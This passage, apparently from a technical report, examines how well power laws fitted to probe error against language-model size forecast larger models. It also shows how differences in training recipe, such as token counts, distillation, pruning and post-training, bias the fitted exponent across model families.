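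Bootstrapping over three seeds also typically underestimates the standard error of their average result by about 18%. Resampling the models instead would not work for small families, because with three sizes, one resample in nine contains the same model three times, so no slope can be fitted. The standard-error formula is the better choice for these families, despite its very wide intervals.

### Forecasting models left out of the fit

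A forecast is a stronger test than a close fit because the constants are not fitted to the held-out model. Wu and Wei fitted the size law to the three or more smallest models in a family and predicted the error of the next larger model, using the largest number of labels. Three families had enough sizes, which gave 72 forecasts across six tasks and two probes.

The size law came within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. For comparison, Wu and Wei drew a straight line of raw error against log size through the two largest models in each fit. That line came within 0.02 in 54% of cases. A straight line through all the fitted models did so in only 46%, because it does not account for the flattening of the raw error.

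Persistence, the forecast that the next model will have the same error as the largest one measured, is a harder baseline to beat. Wu and Wei compared its relative error with the size law's.

| Method | Forecasts within 25% of the measured error |
|---|---|
| Size law | 72% |
| Persistence | 49% |
| Line through the two largest models | 43% |
| Line through all fitted models | 18% |

Persistence does this well because neighbouring models are similar. With an exponent of 0.22, its error stays within 25% until the next model is about 2.8 times as large, and the held-out Qwen2.5 models are only 1.9 to 2.5 times as large as the one before. Both methods would therefore succeed on a task with that exponent if the model lay exactly on the trend. With an exponent of 0.41, the limit is about 1.7 times, so persistence should fail. The size law had a median relative error of 19%, compared with 26% for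 persistence, and was closer in 49 of the 72 cases.

Differences between the methods are clearer when they extrapolate over larger jumps in model size. Wu and Wei fitted results from the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, up to 3 billion parameters, and predicted results for the four larger ones in 11 combinations of task and probe.

| Predicted model (billions) | Size law within 0.02 | Persistence within 0.02 |
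|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| 14 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| 32 | 7 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| 72 | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |

The size law only ties with persistence at 7 billion parameters, but across the two largest models together it is within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for persistence. This is the best evidence that the law captures a trend and not just the similarity of neighbouring models. The benefit of fitting three models rather than two is less clear, because a power law fitted to only the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models was within 0.02 in 59% of cases, or two fewer out of 22. A straight line fitted to the raw error of all three models was that close in only 14% of cases, so most of the benefit comes from using logarithmic axes.

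Forecasts of the whole learning curve, from 32 labels upwards, are less accurate. Wu and Wei's laws were within 0.02 in 47% of 702 predictions for the next size up. They were within 0.02 in 39% of 214 predictions for the jump from 3 billion parameters to 32 and 72 billion, compared with 9% for persistence.

A forecast can be useful for a decision even when it misses the exact error. Laws fitted to the five smaller Qwen2.5 models predicted that the all-layer probe would overtake the last-token probe on the 32-billion-parameter model at 9,300 labels, and the measured curves crossed at 9,100. They also predicted that the all-layer probe's lead would reach 0.012 with a million labels, but the measured lead was below 0.005.

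### How many independent forecasts there are

The 72 next-size forecasts concern only six held-out models, four from Qwen2.5 and one each from Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4. If one of the six is unusually easy to probe, that can affect up to 12 forecasts. The fits also overlap, since each larger Qwen2.5 fit includes the data from the smaller ones, and several tasks share the same facts or requests.

Wu and Wei allow for some of this by resampling the 36 combinations of task, probe and family instead of the individual forecasts. The 95% interval for the size law's lead over persistence in relative error is then 8 to 39 percentage points. For the jump to 32 and 72 billion parameters, where the lead is 45 points, the interval is 9 to 77. Both intervals exclude zero, but like the seed intervals, they are calculated with the models held fixed. The evidence from the longer jump comes from fits to three models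 and predictions for two.

The number of fitted sizes also seems to matter. On Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 forecasts were within 0.02 with three fitted models, and 10 of 12 were with six. But the target also changed from the 7-billion-parameter model to the 72-billion-parameter one, where errors are lower and that tolerance is easier to meet.

A small additional test used the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. The size law came within 0.02 of the measured value in all four next-size forecasts, and persistence did so in two. Four forecasts are too few to show a difference between the two methods, but the models were not among those used to develop the laws.

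### Lessons from fitting loss curves

Researchers who fit scaling laws to training loss usually have dozens or hundreds of runs, but even then, two formulas that fit almost equally well can differ widely in forecast error. On one dataset in *Skaling* (2026), Hoffmann and colleagues' formula accounts for 99.5% of the variance and a newer formula for 99.8%, yet the older formula's error is about three times as large when both are extrapolated to bigger models. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) judge a scaling law by its prediction error on a target model.

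They also found that including checkpoints saved partway through training greatly improves the fit for loss. This finding does not transfer directly to a law relating probe error to model size. Probe error also falls during pretraining, so an earlier checkpoint adds information about training length rather than another model size.

*Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) also summarises their findings that estimates from models close to the target's size are usually best, and that several small models can be more useful than one large model because training runs vary. That study trained every model five times and averaged the predictions. If all the scatter came from random variation between training runs, averaging the metric over five runs would reduce a scatter of 0.05 to 0.022. However, few interpretability researchers can repeat a pretraining run.

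Besiroglu and colleagues refit Hoffmann and colleagues' data and found that rounding the constants in the original paper's main text was enough to noticeably bias the formula's predictions. Rounding the exponent matters more when N is measured in single parameters than in billions. At 70 billion parameters, changing the exponent by 0.005 changes N^(−α) by about 13% if N is in single parameters, but by only 2% if N is in billions. Publishing unrounded constants avoids the problem, and publishing the measurements lets others refit the curve.

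A practical conclusion can hold even when the fitted constants are unreliable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed Hoffmann's analysis in various ways and found that its advice on balancing model size and data held up. Someone fitting a probe curve can similarly check whether a decision, such as which probe to use, stays the same when they change the formula or remove one model.

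Many papers do not give enough detail for such checks. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed over 50 papers on scaling trends, 45 of which fitted power laws, and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the results. They propose a checklist for authors.

### A procedure for four sizes

Suppose a researcher can probe four models from one family and wants to predict the error of a fifth with 128 billion parameters. The measured errors in this invented example are 0.180 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.120 at 2 billion, 0.100 at 8 billion and 0.066 at 32 billion.

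1. **Fix the choices first.** Take the widest span of sizes available. Before measuring, decide on the metric, the number of labels, the test set and the rule for choosing a layer.
2. **Average over seeds.** Train several probes per model and average their errors. Report the variation between seeds separately from the uncertainty of the trend.
3. **Hold out the largest model.** A power law fitted to the three smaller models predicts 0.072 at 32 billion parameters, close to the measured 0.066. Persistence predicts 0.100, and a straight line of raw error through the 2- and 8-billion-parameter models predicts 0.080. If the power law had not beaten both, there would be little reason to use it.
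4. **Refit with two constants.** The fit to all four models gives an exponent of 0.23. The scatter s is 0.031 and the standard error is 0.023. Multiplying the standard error by 4.3 gives a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.33.
5. **Put an interval on the forecast.** In log10 units, the standard error of a forecast at log size x is s√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²), which is 0.050 here. Multiplying by 4.3 and converting back from logarithms gives a forecast of 0.049 with a 95% interval of 0.030 to 0.080. The interval includes 0.066, so these four models do not rule out that the fifth will be no better than the largest one measured.
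6. **Vary the irreducible error instead of fitting it.** Subtracting an assumed constant of 0.03 before taking logarithms fits the four points almost as well and raises the forecast to 0.055. Report both forecasts, along with the four measurements and the unrounded constants.

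## Model sizes trained in different ways

The intervals and forecasts so far assume that the models in a family differ systematically only in size. But developers rarely keep the recipe (everything else about a model's training and architecture) fixed. They often give larger models more data, train small models to imitate a large one, or change the architecture partway up the series. A curve fitted against size then mixes the effects of size and recipe.

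### How a changing recipe biases the exponent

Suppose that a model's probe error E follows

log E = a − α log N + cR,

where R is a recipe variable, such as the logarithm of the number of training tokens, and c is its effect. A researcher who fits log E against log N alone gets the slope

−α + cδ,

where δ is the slope of a straight line fitted to R against log N. This result is exact for least squares. The bias cδ is zero only if the recipe variable has no effect or has no linear trend with log size.

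Token counts are a common source of this bias. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained the four Gemma 3 models, from smallest to largest, on 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens. On log-log axes, token count rises with model size at a slope of 0.64.

Checkpoints from OLMo-3's pretraining give a rough estimate of how a probe's error changes with the number of training tokens. Wu and Wei found that the last-token probe's error on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 after 1.41 million. If every step uses the same number of tokens, the error falls as a power of the token count with an exponent of 0.13. The same calculation for the 32-billion-parameter model gives 0.14.

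The table applies an exponent of 0.13 in tokens and an invented true exponent of 0.20 in size to the Gemma 3 token counts.

| Model size (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Error if every model had 2 trillion tokens | Error with the actual token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.114 | 0.104 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| 27 | 14 | 0.078 | 0.060 |

The fitted exponent is 0.20 for the third column and 0.28 for the last, as the formula predicts (0.20 + 0.13 × 0.64). The second fit shows no sign of the problem. The line accounts for 99.7% of the variance in log error, and no model lies more than about 3% from it.

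Retraining every model with ten random seeds and the same token counts would still give an exponent of about 0.28, and adding more sizes with the same pattern of token counts would only narrow the interval around that value. The exponent is still useful for forecasting a model that continues the pattern. But for a model that departs from it, with 270 billion parameters and trained on 14 trillion tokens, the fitted line predicts an error of 0.031 when the true value is 0.038.

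### Recipe changes in published families

Many developers distill their smaller models, training them to match a larger model's probabilities for the next token instead of learning only from the token that came next in the text. In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google trained the 27-billion-parameter model from scratch on 13 trillion tokens but distilled the 9- and 2-billion-parameter models, on 8 and 2 trillion tokens respectively.

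Google also tested distillation at fixed sizes, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher. The first two rows below give the perplexity (the exponential of the loss), rounded to the nearest whole number. The last row combines them to match the released family, in which only the largest model was trained from scratch.

| Training | 200 million | 400 million | 1 billion | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
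| From scratch | 23 | 19 | 17 | 0.18 |
| Distilled | 21 | 17 | 15 | 0.21 |
| Two smaller models distilled, largest from scratch | 21 | 17 | 17 | 0.12 |

Perplexity keeps falling in both consistent series, but in the mixed one it seems to level off at 400 million parameters.

Gemma 2's token counts bias the exponent in the opposite direction. They rise with size at a slope of 0.81, which would add about 0.10 to a probe's exponent if tokens matter as much as they did in OLMo-3. The net bias depends on how much distillation lowers probe error, which can't be determined from perplexity. Manek found that evaluation awareness is less readable in the largest Gemma 2 model than in the smallest, but the smallest was distilled and the largest was trained from scratch on 6.5 times as many tokens. The 27-billion-parameter model's feed-forward layers are also twice as wide, relative to its activation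 vectors, as those in the other two models, which could affect geometric statistics.

Other developers make small models by pruning, which removes parts of a trained model and then trains what is left. *Small LLMs* (2026) measures how much a pruned model inherits from the original by comparing two models with 4 billion parameters. The one cut from Llama 3.1 8B and retrained on 30 billion tokens averaged 68.6% on a set of benchmarks, while the one trained from scratch on as many tokens averaged 55.5%. The number of tokens used after pruning is therefore a poor measure of the training behind a pruned model, and correcting for it would not remove the bias.

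Ministral-3, one of the five families in Wu and Wei's main study, consists entirely of pruned models. *Ministral 3* (2026) explains that Mistral pruned an earlier model, Mistral Small 3.1, to 14 billion parameters, then to 8 billion and then to 3 billion, with the original model as the teacher at every stage. Shared ancestry could make the three models more alike than models trained separately, which would flatten the curve. The family does have the smallest exponents for the truth task, 0.104 for the all-layer probe and 0.055 for the last-token probe. The last-token exponent is also lower than that of any three consecutive Qwen2.5 sizes. But three sizes so close together are weak evidence, and nobody has trained the same sizes from scratch for comparison.

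The small Apertus models also come from a larger one, with 8 billion parameters. Their developers distilled it using about 1.7 trillion tokens from the final and most heavily filtered phase of its training data, according to *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026).

Many interpretability studies use Meta's Llama models, which were also trained differently at some sizes. Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and distilling from larger Llama 3.1 models. The pair of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B in Jeong's study of anisotropy therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size either.

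In Llama 2, the 70-billion-parameter model uses grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share some of their calculations, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models do not. This difference may be harmless for many metrics. When Google tested a 9-billion-parameter model both ways, the benchmark averages were 50.8 with grouping and 50.3 without. A probe or steering vector that targets individual heads could be more sensitive to the difference.

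The parameter count is ambiguous for Gemma 4, another of Wu and Wei's families. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the two smallest models 2.3 and 4.5 billion "effective" parameters but 5 and 8 billion in total, because they have an extra embedding table for each layer. Wu and Wei counted every parameter they loaded, so their largest Gemma 4 model is 6.1 times the size of their smallest. With effective counts, it would be about 13 times the size. If the probe errors lay exactly on the fitted line, switching to effective counts would lower the all-layer exponent for the truth task from 0.335 to about 0.22, almost the same as Qwen2.5's. Much of the apparent difference between these two families may therefore come from how the parameters are counted.

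The Gemma 4 models also differ in their data and design. Google included audio in the training data for the three smallest dense models but not the largest. The 12-billion-parameter model takes in images and sound without the separate encoders the others use. The report describes the pretraining as similar to Gemma 3's, but its pretraining section gives no token counts from which an outsider could calculate the bias.

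### Suites built for comparison

Some organisations train models so that researchers can compare sizes. EleutherAI trained every model in the main Pythia suite, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same roughly 300 billion tokens in the same order. Any differences between model sizes in Billa's and Xun's steering results on Pythia are therefore not due to different training data. But the number of tokens per parameter falls from about 4,300 in the smallest model to 25 in the largest, and the learning rate also changes with size.

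The Cerebras-GPT models instead keep the number of tokens per parameter constant, so larger models train on more tokens. No suite with models of different sizes can hold both this ratio and the token count constant. Pythia is suited to studying what extra parameters add when the data stays the same, while Cerebras-GPT is suited to studying what happens when developers scale parameters and data together.

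DataDecide, a suite from the Allen Institute for AI, trains every model on about 100 tokens per parameter and repeats the whole series of sizes on 25 different datasets. Researchers can use it to check whether a metric's exponent depends on the training data. They cannot use it to check whether a trend continues at the sizes people deploy, because its largest models have only about 1 billion parameters.

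The same institute's OLMo-3 models are well documented and larger, but come in only two base sizes. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens chosen to improve coding, maths and general knowledge. The last stage, on long texts, differs with size, using 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion for the 32-billion-parameter one.

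### How much the recipe changes probe error

OLMo-3's public checkpoints let researchers compare the effect of the training recipe with the effect of size. The table gives Wu and Wei's results for the last-token probe on the truth task with a million labels, and the exponent each row implies.

| Stage of training | Error at 7 billion | Error at 32 billion | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the first stage | 0.151 | 0.103 | 0.26 |
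| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 | 0.29 |
| After post-training | 0.096 | 0.062 | 0.30 |

The later stages of pretraining lowered the error by 26% in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one, not much less than the 35% reduction from moving to the larger released model. These stages add only about 3% to the token count, so the content of the extra tokens, or the way the developers lowered the learning rate at the end, must matter more than the number of tokens.

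The exponent is similar in every row because each row compares two models at the same training stage. Comparing models at different stages gives very different exponents. The exponent is 0.50 from the 7-billion-parameter model at the end of the first stage to the released 32-billion-parameter model, but 0.05 from the released smaller model to the larger one at the end of the first stage. If the smaller model has also had post-training, its error is lower than the larger model's (0.096 against 0.103), and the trend reverses.

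Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, has a similar effect in Qwen2.5. With 100,000 labels, the last-token probe's error on the instruction-tuned models was 0.60 to 0.87 times its error on the base models. All seven sizes improved, so the exponent changed only from 0.27 to 0.30. If only the three largest had been instruction-tuned, with errors 0.72 times those of their base models, the exponent would have risen to about 0.35.

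Part of this improvement may come from Wu and Wei's choice to put every statement in a chat format and read the activations at the format's last token. This format is closer to an instruction-tuned model's training data than to a base model's. Laws fitted to the base models overestimated the instruction-tuned models' error in all 56 combinations of size and label count, by 0.084 on average. A team that monitors a deployed assistant therefore can't take the constants from its base model, even if the exponent is the same.

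The direction of the effect is also uncertain. The post-trained 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 had errors of 0.036 and 0.037, slightly above the 0.032 predicted for a base model of that size. This prediction extends a line fitted to models of at most 9 billion parameters, so the difference may be forecast error.

Neither total nor active size accurately predicts the errors of the mixture-of-experts models. Besides the Qwen3.5 model, which had an error of 0.044, Wu and Wei tested a Gemma-4 model with 26 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active. Its error was 0.071, while the line for ordinary Gemma-4 models predicts 0.056 at the total size and 0.131 at the active size. Based on each family's size law, an ordinary model with the same error would have about 13 billion parameters for Qwen3.5 and 15 billion for Gemma-4. These are 38% and 59% of the total sizes, so the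 two models don't give a reliable rule for converting total size to equivalent ordinary size.

Families also differ greatly at equal size. The fitted lines for the truth task and the all-layer probe give these errors at 8 billion parameters:

| Family | Error at 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.057 |
| Gemma-4 | 0.072 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.086 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.094 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.106 |

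A Qwen2.5 model would need about 78 billion parameters to match the error of a Qwen3.5 model with 8 billion, so choosing a newer family can lower the error about as much as a tenfold increase in size.

### Pooling families can reverse the trend

When families differ this much, a single line through all of them can slope the wrong way. In the invented example below, error falls with an exponent of 0.20 in both families, but the older family has twice the error of the newer one at any size. That gap is slightly larger than the one between OLMo-3 and Qwen3.5. In the example, a researcher has small models from the newer family and large ones from the older.

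| Family | Model size (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Newer | 1 | 0.120 |
| Newer | 2 | 0.104 |
| Newer | 4 | 0.091 |
| Older | 8 | 0.158 |
| Older | 16 | 0.138 |
| Older | 32 | 0.120 |

In a power law fitted to all six models, error rises by about 4% with each doubling of size. If the older family had supplied the small models instead, the pooled line would fall much too steeply. The same bias formula applies here, with the family as the recipe variable.

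Jeong's study is an extreme case because it has only one model size per family. Every difference in size is therefore also a difference in training recipe, and no statistical adjustment can separate the two.

### Remedies and their costs

The usual correction is to estimate the slope within families. Each family gets its own intercept, which sets its overall level of error, and all families share one exponent. In the example above, this recovers 0.20 exactly. Acharya and colleagues ran this check for their character probes but still describe their results as associations across models rather than scaling laws.

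Fitting separate intercepts adds one parameter per family, so a family with a single size adds nothing to the estimate of the shared exponent. The estimate also depends mostly on the families with the widest range of sizes. Across Wu and Wei's five families, Qwen2.5 would have roughly 70% of the weight. More importantly, separate intercepts remove only what is constant within a family, so they don't correct for differences between sizes, such as Gemma 2's use of distillation for its small models or Gemma 3's varying token counts.

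A narrow interval for one family doesn't measure uncertainty about other families. To estimate that uncertainty, a researcher can resample whole families and refit the curve each time, keeping models with a common recipe together. With five families this estimate is crude, since about a third of the resamples would leave out Qwen2.5.

A simpler approach is to treat the five families' exponents as five measurements. For the truth task and the all-layer probe, they average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.12, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.40 for the average. For a single new family, the 95% interval is −0.12 to 0.62. Random error in the shorter families accounts for some of this spread, but a team without measurements from its own family still has little basis for predicting that family's exponent.

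Researchers can control for differences in token count by probing a checkpoint of each model size after the same number of tokens, or the same number of tokens per parameter. This requires intermediate checkpoints, which few developers publish, and it multiplies the number of models to probe. A checkpoint from the middle of a run also differs from a finished model trained on that many tokens, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end. In OLMo-3, a comparison at matched points in the first stage would miss the 26 to 30% reduction in error that came later.

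Researchers can also plot probe error against pretraining loss instead of model size. If models of different sizes at different stages of training fall on one curve, probe error depends on how well a model predicts text, and size has no separate effect at a given loss. If they form separate curves, size or training recipe also affects probe error in ways that loss doesn't capture. Loss per token is not comparable between model families that divide text into tokens differently, so researchers must convert it to loss per character or byte and measure it on the same text.

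Benchmark scores can also serve as the horizontal axis. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, summarises the scores of many public models in a few measures of general capability. They found that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn training compute into capability. This axis is practical for a team about to monitor an existing model, because running benchmarks is usually cheaper than collecting thousands of labels. For a model that hasn't been trained yet, the team would first have to forecast the benchmark scores.

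The result then depends on the choice of benchmark, as with the Gemma-4 mixture-of-experts model. On the fitted line for ordinary Gemma-4 models, error falls from 0.080 at 12 billion parameters to 0.051 at 31 billion. The mixture-of-experts model has an error of 0.071, about a quarter of the way from the first value to the second on a logarithmic scale. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, its score is 68% of the way from the 12-billion-parameter model's score to the 31-billion-parameter model's. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it is 24% of the way, and on a test of difficult command-line tasks it scores below the smaller model.

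Only Humanity's Last Exam would have placed the model about where its probe error does, but picking that benchmark after seeing the error would prove nothing. Google also measured these scores on post-trained models that reason before answering, while Wu and Wei probed the base models. A fair test would use benchmarks chosen in advance and run on the same checkpoints as the probes.
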